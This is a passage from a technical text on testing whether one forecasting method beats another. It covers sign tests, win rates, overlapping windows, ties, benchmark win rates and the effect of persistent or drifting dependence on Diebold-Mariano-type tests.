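$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\text{network's total squared error}}{\text{random walk's total squared error}} .$$

The results for the larger of their two networks were:

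| Test window | $R^2$ | HAC p-value | 95% bootstrap interval for $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | 0.0048 | 0.324 | −0.0035 to 0.0127 |
| First half of 2025 | −0.0042 | 0.637 | −0.0234 to 0.0110 |
| Second half of 2025 | −0.0238 | 0.069 | −0.0456 to −0.0017 |

In the last window, the bootstrap interval lies entirely below zero, which suggests that the network was worse than the random walk, but the HAC test is not significant at the 5% level. Zhong and colleagues explain that the HAC test tests an average difference, while the bootstrap interval is for a ratio. On volatile days both the difference and the random walk's error can be large, so the ratio may vary less from sample to sample than the difference.

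This explains why the two measures of uncertainty can differ, but the null hypothesis is the same. $R^2$ is the average difference divided by the random walk's mean squared error, so one is zero exactly when the other is. On the $R^2$ scale, the HAC interval runs from about −0.050 to 0.002. The two intervals are therefore very similar, although the HAC interval includes zero and the other does not.

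The bootstrap result is not strong evidence against the network. With 125 days and blocks of ten, the corresponding fixed-b critical value is 2.20 instead of 1.96, and widening the interval by that ratio would make it include zero. The interval is also the only one of six, for two networks in three windows, that excludes zero.

Zhong and colleagues also tested an average that can differ in sign from their main one. The main average gives every bond on every day equal weight, while the alternative gives every day equal weight, however many bonds traded. A network that did well only on days with few bonds could win on the alternative and lose on the main average. The choice hardly mattered here, since the larger network's p-values over the whole test period were 0.248 and 0.224.

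The three half-years can also serve as blocks for an Ibragimov-Müller test. Multiplying each $R^2$ by the random walk's mean squared error gives average differences of 0.019, −0.017 and −0.215. Their t-statistic is −0.97, and the critical value with two degrees of freedom is 4.30. The last difference is much larger in magnitude than the other two, which keeps the statistic close to −1. One bad half-year is weak evidence that the network would do worse than the random walk in the next one.

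## Counting the windows each method wins

A simpler comparison is to count the windows in which the model has a lower loss than the baseline. Readers can understand a result of 30 wins in 40 windows without knowing the loss function, which they would need to know to interpret an average difference of 0.03. One extreme window cannot dominate the count, because each window counts once, however large the difference in loss. The count also helps to show whether an average gain is widespread or comes from a few windows.

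Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, measured how much this resistance to outliers helps. They took 191 economic series from a forecasting competition, divided the annual and the quarterly series into five groups each, and ranked 11 or 13 forecasting methods within each group. A reliable measure should give similar rankings in every group. The average rank correlation between groups was 0.70 for the share of series in which a method beat a random walk, but only 0.20 for the root-mean-squared error. For one-year-ahead forecasts, the root-mean-squared error would have needed 170 series to be as reliable as the win share with 18.

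But a win rate ignores the size of the errors. Armstrong and Collopy also compared each measure's ranking with a consensus of all six measures they studied. Four had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the consensus, while the win rate had 0.69, probably because it ignores size. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, left win rates out of their comparison because they ignore error size.

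### The sign test and the signed-rank test

Let W be the number of windows that the model wins, and suppose for now that there are no ties. If the model and the baseline are equally likely to win each window, and the windows are independent, W has the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin:

$$P(W=w) = \binom{n}{w}\frac{1}{2^n}.$$

The p-value of the two-sided sign test is the total probability of all win counts at least as far from n/2 as the observed one. For nine wins in ten windows, these counts are 0, 1, 9 and 10, so the p-value is (1 + 10 + 10 + 1)/1024 = 0.021. When there are many windows, the forecaster can instead compare $(W-n/2)/\sqrt{n/4}$ with normal critical values. With 60 independent windows, 39 wins are enough for significance at the 5% level.

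DelSole and Tippett (2016), in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks*, plot the count as a walk that goes up one step for each win and down one for each loss. After n windows with W wins, the walk is at 2W − n, and about 95% of fair-coin walks are within $1.96\sqrt{n}$ of zero. The plot also shows when the wins occurred. In a comparison, starting in 1999, of monthly forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures, one American climate model fell significantly behind all the others within a few years. Earlier studies had traced its poor forecasts to new satellite data, which shifted the model's average in late 1998. The 95% band applies to a single n chosen in advance, so a forecaster who checks the walk after every window has more than a 5% chance of seeing a fair-coin walk leave the band.

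The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses some information about the size of the loss differences. The forecaster ranks them by absolute value, from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Under the null hypothesis this sum has mean n(n + 1)/4 and variance n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24. The test requires independent differences, each with a distribution that is symmetric about zero. Diebold and Lopez note that it can be more powerful than the sign test when symmetry holds.

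### Winning more often and having the lower average loss

The Diebold-Mariano test asks whether the expected loss difference is zero. The sign test asks whether its median is zero, which without ties means that each method has an equal chance of winning. These hypotheses are the same if the distribution is symmetric, but otherwise one can be true and the other false. Two examples with ten independent windows show how far apart the results can be:

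| | Nine won by 0.1, one lost by 2 | Nine lost by 0.1, one won by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss difference | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| t-statistic | −0.52 | 0.52 |
| Win rate | 90% | 10% |
| Sign test p-value | 0.021, favours the model | 0.021, favours the baseline |
| Signed-rank p-value | 0.092, favours the model | 0.092, favours the baseline |

In the first case the model wins significantly more often but has the higher average loss. The signed-rank test also favours the model, because it gives the one large loss rank 10 and each small win an average rank of 5, so the loss counts only twice as much as a win despite being 20 times as large.

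A significant sign test is evidence against equal expected losses only if the differences are roughly symmetric. If a model wins by 0.1 with probability 0.9 and loses by 0.9 with probability 0.1, its expected advantage is zero, yet with enough windows the sign test will almost certainly, and correctly, reject its own null hypothesis that wins and losses are equally likely. If a model instead wins by 2 half the time and loses by 1 the other half, its expected advantage is 0.5, but the sign test has no power to detect it.

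Diebold and Lopez add that a zero median difference does not imply equal median losses. Equal median losses also do not show that each method wins half the time.

### How overlap affects the count

Overlapping test windows make wins come in runs, but the binomial test treats each window's result as independent. The expected win rate is still one half under the null hypothesis, but the number of wins varies more than the binomial formula assumes, so the test's p-value is too small.

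For normally distributed differences with a median of zero, the size of the error can be calculated. If the differences in two windows have correlation ρ, the probability that the model wins both is $1/4 + \arcsin(\rho)/(2\pi)$. Subtracting 1/4, the probability under independence, gives the covariance of the two win indicators, which equal 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Each indicator has a variance of 1/4, so their correlation is

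$$\rho_{win} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho).$$

$\rho_{win}$ is zero when ρ is zero, so overlap affects the indicators over the same lags as the differences, up to $K_0$. When ρ is strictly between 0 and 1, $\rho_{win}$ is positive but smaller than ρ. With q = 4, the triangular correlations of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 become 0.54, 0.33 and 0.16. The variance of the win rate is then 1 + 2(0.54 + 0.33 + 0.16) = 3.07 times the binomial variance, while the variance of the average difference rises by a factor of 4. In a long series, the uncorrected sign test rejects a true null hypothesis about 26% of the time. With q = 12, the variance of the win rate is 8.8 times the binomial variance, and the test rejects a true null about half the time.

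Dividing the number of windows by q therefore overcorrects the win count. Forty windows with q = 4 are equivalent to about 10 independent windows for the average difference but about 13 for the win rate. Each win or loss discards the size of the difference, and overlapping windows add a little evidence to the count by recovering some of that information. For normal differences, the sign test needs about 57% more windows than the t-test for the same power when the differences are independent, but only about 20% more when q = 4 and both tests are properly corrected. *A robustification of the sign test under mixing conditions*, which modifies the sign test for dependent data, also gives examples in which dependence drastically changes the relative efficiency of two tests.

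### Correcting the count

The most direct correction applies the Newey-West estimator to the indicators. The forecaster assigns each window $u_i$ = 0.5 for a win and −0.5 for a loss, and calculates

$$z_{win} = \frac{\bar u}{\sqrt{\hat V_u/n}},$$

where $\hat V_u$ is the Newey-West estimate for the series $u_i$. Any program that computes the Diebold-Mariano statistic can do this with u in place of d. Suppose a model wins 48 of 75 windows with q = 4. The binomial p-value is about 0.02. If the variance factor is 3.07, the corrected statistic is 1.38 and the p-value is 0.17.

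As before, too narrow a bandwidth understates the variance. With K = 3, the Bartlett weights give an expected variance factor of 2.22 instead of 3.07, so the statistic is 17% too large and the test rejects a true null hypothesis about 10% of the time. A wider bandwidth with fixed-b critical values is safer. The correction also fails when a model wins nearly every window. If it wins all of them, the indicators do not vary, $\hat V_u$ is zero, and the statistic cannot be computed.

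Diebold and Lopez describe an alternative that needs no variance estimate. If dependence ends after lag k − 1, the forecaster can split the windows into k interleaved series, each containing every kth window. With k = 4, the first series holds windows 1, 5, 9, …, and the second holds windows 2, 6, 10, …. The windows within each series are independent, so the forecaster runs an exact sign test on each series at level α/k and rejects the null hypothesis if any test is significant. By the Bonferroni inequality, the overall false-positive rate is at most α.

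This guarantee greatly reduces the test's power. With 40 windows and q = 4, each series has ten windows and is tested at the 1.25% level, so it rejects only with ten wins or ten losses. If the model truly wins 80% of windows, a given series has an 11% chance of ten wins, and the chance that at least one of the four series has ten wins is at most about 36%. Testing only the first series at the full 5% level, which Diebold and Lopez also suggest, requires at least nine wins in ten and detects the model's advantage 38% of the time. With 75 windows and q = 12, the split test can never reject, because the longest series has seven windows and even seven wins give a p-value of 0.016, above the threshold of 0.0042.

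Splitting and skipping windows both fail if dependence lasts longer than the forecaster assumes. DelSole and Tippett tried Bonferroni corrections and skipping months, but the forecast errors remained correlated even after 12 months, and the conclusions depended on the method. They used the ordinary sign test anyway and interpreted a rejection as evidence against independent fair-coin tosses. They argue that if one method's wins persist, it makes sense to lean towards that method in the next forecast. This is reasonable if the skill itself persists, but not if the wins persist only because the test windows overlap.

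### Resampling whole trajectories

A third correction is a block bootstrap in which each block is a whole cluster of related windows. Fang and Mengaldo (2026) used it to test win rates in *Dynamics-Aware Weighting for Deep Learning Forecasts of Chaotic Systems*. They trained the same neural network in four ways to forecast a chaotic wave equation. Their own method gives more weight to dynamically complex states, and DenseWeight to statistically rare ones. RandomWeight randomly shuffles the weights from their method, and standard training weights all examples equally.

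They ran forecasts from 14,778 starting points and found 21,146 short windows around the most complex moments. The method with the lowest total error in a window won it. Windows from the same forecast trajectory are related, so Fang and Mengaldo counted the wins and windows in each of the 13,111 trajectories that had at least one such window. They then drew 13,111 trajectories with replacement, recalculated the win rates, and repeated this 10,000 times:

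| Method | Win rate | 95% interval | Lead of the new method, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 42.4% | 41.7% to 43.1% | |
| RandomWeight | 28.1% | 27.5% to 28.8% | 14.3 (13.0 to 15.5) |
| DenseWeight | 24.4% | 23.8% to 25.0% | 18.0 (16.8 to 19.2) |
| Standard | 5.1% | 4.8% to 5.4% | 37.3 (36.5 to 38.2) |

With four methods, each would win 25% of the windows by chance. The win rates add up to 100%, so one method's rate can rise only if another's falls. Fang and Mengaldo therefore calculated separate intervals for the differences between methods, which is the right way to test whether the new method leads.

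However, the trajectories probably overlap. The test record has only about 15,000 time steps, so nearly every step must be a starting point. Each forecast runs for 80 steps, so neighbouring trajectories share 79 of them, and the same wave event can appear in dozens of trajectories. If 80 successive trajectories carried no more information than one, the intervals would be about nine times as wide. The interval for the new method's win rate would then be roughly 36% to 49%, and the interval for its lead over RandomWeight would be about 3 to 25 points. The main result holds even under this severe correction, but the published intervals are almost certainly too narrow. It would have been better to resample long stretches of neighbouring starting points together.

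The study also shows why a win rate among several methods can mislead. RandomWeight won more windows than DenseWeight, but DenseWeight had the lower average error at every forecast length reported. Part of this conflict may arise because the averages cover whole forecasts, not just the complex moments. DenseWeight may also have often come second to the new method, which doesn't count as a win. Counting the windows in which one method beats the other, regardless of how any third method did, is a better way to compare two methods.

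### Ties

Ties are rare when losses are continuous, but they are common when a loss counts mistakes or when the model sometimes makes the same forecast as the baseline. DelSole and Tippett recommend dropping tied windows. Others count each tie as half a win for each method, so the two win rates still add up to 100%.

Ties should not be counted as half-wins in the binomial formula. Suppose a model wins 15 of 40 independent windows, loses 5 and ties 20. Dropping the ties leaves 15 wins in 20, with a two-sided p-value of 0.041. Counting each tie as half a win gives 25 wins in 40 and raises the p-value to 0.15, because the formula treats each tie as a coin toss although ties add no variation.

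When windows overlap, the forecaster should keep ties and set $u_i = 0$ for them. Dropping them would make neighbours of windows that are several steps apart, so the autocovariances would refer to the wrong lags. Ties also mean that a zero median difference no longer implies equal chances of winning and losing. If a model wins 45% of windows, loses 5% and ties 50%, the median difference is zero, but the model is nine times as likely to win as to lose. The sign test that drops ties tests for equal chances of winning and losing, so it would reject given enough windows.

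### Win rates in forecasting benchmarks

Recent benchmarks usually report a win rate beside a measure of average accuracy, but the wins are across data sets, not across windows. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, compare forecasting models on 100 tasks, such as predicting energy demand or retail sales. They average each model's error over up to 20 windows per task and then record one win or loss per task against every other model, with ties as half-wins. The second measure, the skill score, is the average reduction in error relative to a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the previous season:

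$$\text{skill} = 1-\left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{\text{model's error}_r}{\text{baseline's error}_r}\right)^{1/R},$$

where R is the number of tasks. Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that a single task cannot dominate. The two measures can rank models differently, as a selection of their results for probabilistic forecasts shows:

| Model | Average win rate | Skill score |
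|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% |
| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% |
| Statistical ensemble | 45.5% | 20.7% |
| CatBoost | 34.4% | 23.0% |

FlowState, Toto and TabPFN-TS rank in opposite orders by how often they win and by how much they reduce error on average. CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, wins less often than the ensemble of statistical models but reduces error more on average.

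The average win rate also depends on which other models are compared. In the 2025 results, TimesFM-2.5 had a skill score of 42.2% and a win rate of 79.6%. *$t_0$* (2026) reports the same skill score on the 100 tasks for its lower-scoring model, t0-alpha, but a win rate of 59.6%, probably because t0-alpha was compared with stronger models. A win rate against one fixed baseline does not depend on which other models are included.

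*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) reports each model's average rank over 97 combinations of data set, frequency and forecast length, along with its error relative to the seasonal naive forecast. If M models compete and there are no ties, a model's average win rate against the others is (M − average rank)/(M − 1). Average rank and relative error can disagree widely in small groups of tasks. For sales data, a neural network called TFT had the lowest relative error, 0.364, but an average rank of 8.00, while TimesFM had a relative error of 0.365 and an average rank of 2.75.

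Several papers follow the same practice. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) adopts both fev-bench measures, and *Timestral* (2026) reports pairwise win rates alongside its average scores. *Tafsut* (2026) gives pairwise win rates with 95% intervals from 1,000 resamples of the 100 tasks, using the same tasks for both models in each resample. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) applies signed-rank tests across tasks and reports p-values below one in a million against every baseline on fev-bench.

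These intervals and tests treat tasks as independent. This is plausible for fev-bench, which draws its 100 tasks from 96 data sets and avoids repeating a data set at several forecast lengths. It is less plausible for GIFT-Eval, whose 97 tasks come from 23 data sets. Its test windows do not overlap within a task, but a model that suits one data set may win at all three forecast lengths, and those wins are not independent evidence.

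Benchmark rules can also create ties. If a model has trained on data from a fev-bench task, Shchur and colleagues replace its score with that of another model, Chronos-Bolt. This made Moirai-2.0 tie with Chronos-Bolt on 28% of tasks. Each tie counts as half a win, so Moirai-2.0's win rate against Chronos-Bolt must lie between 14% and 86%.

A high win rate across tasks suggests that a model will do well on a new data set of a similar kind. It is weak evidence of how often the model will win in future windows of one series, because the benchmark averages over windows before counting wins. A win rate from a single series is no evidence of how the model will do on other series.

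### When the count and the t-statistic disagree

If the win rate and the corrected t-statistic both favour the model, the gain is probably widespread as well as positive on average. But both come from the same loss differences, so the second result adds much less evidence than a new experiment would. The win rate and the average difference have a correlation of 0.80 when the loss differences are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and 0.91 when q = 4. At the 5% level, two tests with a correlation of 0.80 would both reject a true null hypothesis about 2.2% of the time, compared with 0.25% for independent tests, so multiplying the two p-values would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

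If the t-statistic is significant but the win rate is unremarkable, the model's wins may be larger than its losses. For example, if a model wins 20 of 40 independent windows by 3 and loses the other 20 by 1, the win rate is 50% but the t-statistic is 3.1. The sign test may also have too little power. In simulations by Reineke, Baggett and Elfessi, the t-test was more powerful than the sign test even for some distributions that were not normal, especially those with few extreme values. An unremarkable win count therefore does not justify dismissing a significant average difference, but the forecaster should plot the differences to see how many windows produce the gain.

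A model that wins most windows but has no clear average advantage has usually lost a few windows by a wide margin. Which result matters depends on how the forecasts are used. A retailer whose costs grow with the size of each error should rely on the average, if the loss function reflects those costs. If the wide margins come from recording mistakes, the win rate may be the better guide, although it would be better still to correct the data.

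The forecaster should choose the main test before seeing the results. Running both tests at the 5% level and reporting whichever is significant raises the false-positive rate to about 8% in the independent normal case, even if each test alone has a 5% rate.

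## Whether dependence ends where the overlap ends

A correction that stops at $K_0$, the last lag at which windows overlap, is adequate only if $\gamma_j = 0$ for every j above $K_0$. The dates of the windows determine $K_0$ but don't show whether this condition holds. The condition can fail because a crude baseline makes persistent errors, as mentioned earlier, because a model that adjusts too slowly to news repeats the same error, or because one method is better for a long period and then worse.

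Re-estimated parameters create a weaker dependence that can last much longer. In McCracken's design, described earlier, the baseline always forecasts zero and the model forecasts the average of the latest R observations. If shocks are normal with variance $\sigma^2$ and the methods have equal expected losses, the autocovariances for one-step-ahead forecasts are

$$\gamma_j = -\frac{2\sigma^4}{R^2}\,a_j(2-a_j), \qquad a_j = 1-\frac{j}{R}, \qquad 1\le j<R .$$

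These correlations are negative because a surprise that helps the model today tends to pull its later averages away from the true mean. With R = 75, none is larger than 0.0034 in absolute value, which is far too small to see in a plot, but together the 74 correlations reduce the long-run variance to about two thirds of the ordinary variance. A test that ignores them rejects a true null hypothesis too rarely, 1.7% of the time. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, give an example where the variance of the uncorrected statistic approaches 1/2 instead of 1 as the training window gets longer. The rejection rate would then be only 0.6%.

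### A nowcast with no overlap

Persistent baseline errors usually have the opposite effect. Coroneo and Iacone found a clear example when they tested the US Survey of Professional Forecasters' forecasts of the current quarter's unemployment rate (nowcasts) against forecasts of no change from 2007 to 2016. Successive forecasts did not overlap, so $K_0$ was 0 and the standard test used the ordinary variance. The statistic was 2.83 in favour of the survey, which is significant at the 1% level with normal critical values.

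However, the loss differences had autocorrelations of 0.665 at lag 1 and 0.298 at lag 2. With a Bartlett estimate and M = 6, the statistic fell from 2.83 to 1.81, which is not significant at the 5% level even with the normal critical value of 1.96. The estimated long-run variance was therefore (2.83/1.81)² = 2.4 times the ordinary variance. The first two lags account for all of this increase, since their Bartlett-weighted autocorrelations give a ratio of 1 + 2(0.83 × 0.665 + 0.67 × 0.298) = 2.5.

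Most of the dependence came from the baseline. The no-change forecast's errors had autocorrelations of 0.698 and 0.619, compared with 0.258 and 0.214 for the survey's errors. One would expect this in a decade with a deep recession, because when unemployment rises for several quarters in a row, a forecast of no change is too low every time.

### When the shared part cancels

Persistent forecast errors do not always make the loss differences persistent. Suppose the baseline's error is $c_i + u_i$ and the model's is $c_i + v_i$, where $c_i$ is a shared error that neither method could avoid. With squared-error loss,

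$$d_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2 + 2c_i(u_i-v_i).$$

If $c_i$ has mean zero and is independent of $u_i$ and $v_i$, the autocovariance of the product $c_i(u_i-v_i)$ at lag j is

$$\gamma_c(j)\left[\gamma_w(j)+\bar w^2\right],$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the autocovariance of the shared error, $w_i = u_i - v_i$, $\gamma_w$ is its autocovariance and $\bar w$ is its mean. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ are independent from one window to the next and have the same mean, both terms in the brackets are zero. The loss differences are then uncorrelated, however persistent the shared error is. If one method is more biased than the other, $\bar w$ is not zero and the persistence of $c_i$ carries over into d.

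Coroneo and Iacone's study of strong dependence compared euro-area inflation forecasts from an autoregressive model with a ten-year rolling average. One quarter ahead, the lag-1 autocorrelation of squared errors was −0.09 for the model and 0.85 for the baseline. The loss differences also had an autocorrelation of 0.85, so using a good model did not reduce the dependence. Eight quarters ahead, the autocorrelations were 0.73 for the model and 0.88 for the baseline. Some of the shared error cancelled in the loss differences, but their autocorrelation was still high, at 0.65.

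### Strong dependence

To measure how much damage persistence does, Coroneo and Iacone simulated a series with a constant and a persistent component:

$$y_t = \alpha + x_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad x_t = \phi x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t .$$

The model forecasts $x_{t-1}$ and omits the constant α, while the baseline forecasts α and omits $x_{t-1}$. The baseline's errors are therefore strongly autocorrelated when φ is high. The two have equal expected losses when α² equals the variance of x. To make the null hypothesis false, Coroneo and Iacone lowered α until the model's expected squared error was 1 lower than the baseline's. They ran 10,000 simulations of each case. The table shows how often the fixed-b test rejected equal accuracy at the 5% level, with a bandwidth of √n, rounded down. The table's second column follows from the design.

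| φ | Lag-1 correlation of d under the null | n = 50, null true | n = 50, null false | n = 100, null true | n = 100, null false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.2% | 81.7% | 4.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 5.6% | 48.2% | 4.7% | 82.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% | 23.7% |
| 0.85 | 0.34 | 15.5% | 9.3% | 12.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 22.9% | 15.7% | 18.0% | 11.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 38.0% | 34.3% | 30.9% | 26.6% |
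| 0.99 | 0.91 | 71.0% | 70.6% | 64.5% | 64.1% |

As φ rises to 0.75, the test loses most of its power, mainly because the data contain less information. With 100 forecasts, even an ideal test using the true long-run variance would detect the difference only about 29% of the time, compared with 23.7% for the actual test. From φ = 0.85 upwards, the test rejects no more often when the null hypothesis is false than when it is true, so a rejection gives no evidence about which method is better. The rising percentages in the last rows are false positives in both cases.

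This happens because a short record may contain only part of one long swing in the loss differences. The average then depends mostly on which part the record covers, and the deviations from that average look small. The threshold depends on persistence relative to the length of the record, so the same φ does less harm in a longer record.

A wider bandwidth lowers the false-positive rate but still leaves it too high. With φ = 0.9 and 50 forecasts, the rate fell from 35.3% at M = 2 to 22.9% at M = 7 and 17.8% at M = 50. The most cautious estimate, which uses a single periodogram value, still gave 11.2%. Coroneo and Iacone say that choosing the bandwidth automatically would avoid the worst results but would not solve the problem.

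The lag-1 correlation alone is not enough to tell which row applies. The unemployment nowcast had a lag-1 correlation of 0.665, close to the value in the row for φ = 0.95. But at lag 2 the simulated series in that row has a correlation of 0.59, about twice the nowcast's 0.298. The nowcast's dependence faded much sooner, so a bandwidth of 6 could capture most of it.

The euro-area comparison is closer to the difficult cases. One quarter ahead, over 44 quarters, the autoregressive model had a mean squared error of 0.135, while the baseline, a constant forecast of 2%, had 1.418. But the differences in squared error had autocorrelations of 0.86, 0.64, 0.44 and 0.32 at the first four lags, and these alone reduce the 44 quarters to about eight effective observations. The test rejected equal accuracy at the 5% level with every Bartlett bandwidth tried, though only narrowly at M = 44, where the statistic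 was 4.82 and the critical value 4.81. It did not reject with one or two periodogram values, the settings Coroneo and Iacone trust most here. They suspect that the test lacked power, which is plausible because the baseline's mean squared error was about ten times as large.

### Long memory

In the simulations above, autocorrelations decline geometrically, so a long enough record solves the problem. With long memory, the autocovariances decline roughly in proportion to $j^{2\delta-1}$, where δ lies between 0 and 1/2. Their sum is therefore infinite, so there is no finite long-run variance to estimate. The standard error of the average shrinks in proportion to $n^{\delta-1/2}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. With δ = 0.4, quadrupling the data reduces it by only 13%, instead of 50%.

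In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy under Long Memory*, Kruse, Leschinski and Will (2016) prove that the standard test's false-positive rate then approaches 100% as the record gets longer. In their simulations with δ = 0.4 and only 50 observations, the rate was about 65% with normal critical values and 40% with fixed-b values. They also show that the loss differences can inherit long memory from the forecasts and the target, especially when the forecasts are biased. If both forecasts are unbiased and share the target's persistent component with equal weight, the memory can partly or completely cancel, much as in the example with the shared error $c_i$.

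Kruse and colleagues recommend tests that estimate δ and adjust the standard error or the critical values. They matter for forecasts of stock-market volatility, which is well known to have long memory. Under standard and fixed-b tests, adding the volatility implied by option prices significantly improved the forecasts, but under the adjusted tests the improvement was mostly not significant. These methods need long records, because δ cannot be estimated reliably from 50 or 100 observations. Coroneo and Iacone point out that the volatility study had 4,883 observations and that its approach does not suit the sample sizes usual in macroeconomics.

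### When the advantage drifts

So far the expected loss difference has been the same in every window. If it changes, for example because the model does well in recessions and badly in recoveries, the deviations from $\bar d$ contain the drift as well as the noise. Let v be the variance of the expected difference over the record. If the drift is slow compared with the bandwidth, every included autocovariance increases by about v. The Bartlett weights on all positive and negative lags, including lag 0, add up to M, so

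$$\hat V \approx V + Mv .$$

Suppose the noise is independent with variance 1, and the expected difference is 0.5 in the first half of the record and −0.5 in the second. Then v is 0.25, and with M = 12 the estimate is about 4 instead of 1. The standard error doubles, and widening the bandwidth makes it even larger.

Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, consider a null hypothesis that allows the expected difference to change as long as it averages zero over the record. They prove that when it does change, the standard test's size falls to zero as n grows. In their simulations, the expected difference moved smoothly from −a to a, with independent noise of variance 1. With a = 0.3, the test rejected 1.6% of the time for 75 forecasts and 0.6% for 300. Drift also reduces the test's power. In one design with 75 forecasts,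 where a larger average advantage came with more drift, power barely rose above 5% however large the advantage was.

Their remedy leaves the average difference in the numerator unchanged but estimates the variance from deviations around a local average, which follows the drift. In the same simulations, the modified test rejected 4.9% of the time for 75 forecasts and 5.0% for 300. They also compared the absolute errors of UK house price forecasts over 132 quarters. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the modified test lowered the one-sided p-value in favour of an autoregressive benchmark over a model based on rents from 0.211 to 0.036. For forecasts of US output growth, where the advantage drifted less, the two tests usually led to the same conclusion.

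The modified test is risky when windows overlap heavily, because a local average also removes genuine positive autocorrelation. With Harvey and colleagues' settings and 75 forecasts, the local average weights neighbouring windows by a bell curve with a standard deviation of only about three windows. One of their simulated series has a long-run variance 3.9 times its ordinary variance, close to the factor of 4 for 75% overlap. On that series, the modified test rejected a true null hypothesis 8.8% of the time and the standard test 6.7%. With q = 12, the local average would follow much of the correlation that overlap creates, and the false rejection rate would probably be higher.

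Drift should sometimes raise the standard error. If the question is which method did better on average in this period, the drift is part of the answer and should not count as noise. But if good and bad spells occur at random, and the forecaster wants to know which method will do better in future, the few spells in the record are a small sample, and the standard error should reflect how much they vary.

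### Advantages that cancel in the average

An average near zero can mean that the methods are equally good throughout or that each was better for part of the time. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, look for such periods by averaging the loss differences over every stretch of w consecutive forecasts and taking the largest average in absolute value, relative to its standard error:

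$$\max_j \frac{|\bar d_{j,w}|}{\sqrt{\hat V/w}} .$$

A search over many stretches is likely to find a large value by chance, so the test needs larger critical values. Demetrescu and colleagues derive them from the Gumbel distribution, which describes the maximum of many random values. Their null hypothesis is that the expected difference is zero at every date, so a rejection can mean that one method was better only for a while. They keep w to a small fraction of the record, which also limits the effect of errors in estimated parameters.

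In one simulation, the first method was more accurate early in the record, the two were equally accurate in the middle, and the second was more accurate late. With 400 forecasts, the rolling-mean test detected a difference up to about 35% of the time, compared with about 3% for the Diebold-Mariano test. With 50 forecasts, the rolling-mean test detected one only about 2% of the time, so it needs a long record. The Diebold-Mariano test is more powerful when one method has a constant advantage.

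Demetrescu and colleagues applied it to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, with 124 to 227 quarters per comparison. The survey beat simple statistical forecasts mainly in short recessions, and the two were about equally accurate in calmer times. A manager who needs warning of a recession would value the survey more than its average advantage suggests.

The rolling-mean test still depends on $\hat V$, so it also requires choosing a bandwidth. Very large forecast errors during the COVID-19 pandemic raised $\hat V$ for unemployment and output, which made differences in other periods harder to detect. Changes in volatility can also cause false positives, and Demetrescu and colleagues provide a version of the test that rescales the differences by their local variance.

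### Checking a data set

A plot of d in time order shows most of the serious problems, such as runs on one side of zero that last much longer than the overlap, a trend, or a few windows that dominate the average. Adding the two loss series to the plot shows whether long runs come from the baseline.

The next check is the autocorrelations of d beyond $K_0$. Many programs draw a 95% band at $\pm 1.96/\sqrt n$, which is too narrow here because it assumes no correlation at any lag. If correlations stop at $K_0$, the approximate standard error of a later sample autocorrelation is

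$$\sqrt{\frac{1+2\sum_{j=1}^{K_0}\rho_j^2}{n}} .$$

For 75 windows and triangular correlations with q = 4, this standard error is 0.19, so the band should be ±0.38 instead of ±0.23. A band this wide can hide important dependence. Correlations of 0.1 at each of the five lags after $K_0$ would all fall inside it, yet together they would raise the long-run variance by a quarter.

If each method makes only one forecast per period, it is better to examine the per-period differences $x_t$, which have no correlation from overlap. With 28-day windows that start every seven days, 75 windows cover 546 days, so the band for the daily autocorrelations is only ±0.08. If these autocorrelations are close to zero, the overlap rule is probably adequate. If the methods issue new forecasts at each origin, the forecaster can collect the differences at one fixed horizon h and check for correlation beyond lag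 h − 1.

The forecaster should then repeat the test with several bandwidths, for example $K_0 + 1$ and two and four times that, each with its own fixed-b critical value. *ForeComp* plots these results automatically. Comparing the variance estimates is also useful. For 75 windows and q = 4, overlap alone would give Bartlett estimates of about 2.6, 3.0 and 3.0 times the ordinary variance at M = 4, 8 and 16. An estimate that keeps rising suggests longer dependence, and one that rises in proportion to M suggests drift. However, at M = 16 the estimate typically varies by about half its value from sample to sample, so only a large rise is informative.

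Coroneo and Iacone also suggest a unit-root test, which checks whether a series wanders without returning to a fixed mean. Failing to reject a unit root is a warning, but it can also reflect low power. In their inflation data, the test failed to reject for the autoregressive model's forecast errors at seven of eight horizons, which they attribute to low power. A rejection rules out only the most extreme persistence and does not show that correlation ends at $K_0$.

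If the conclusion is the same at every reasonable bandwidth, the forecaster does not need to know exactly where the dependence ends. If the conclusion changes with the bandwidth, the most useful evidence is a record with many separate periods in which either method could gain or lose an advantage. Five years of daily forecasts with one recession contain only one observation of how the methods compare in a recession, and starting test windows more often does not add another. The forecaster then needs older data, or comparable series whose recessions came at different times.

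## One-sided tests and the hypothesis being tested

A forecaster who has settled on a standard error still has to decide which hypothesis to test. So far the null hypothesis has been that the expected loss difference is exactly zero. A one-sided test uses

$$H_0: E(d) \le 0 \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: E(d) > 0,$$

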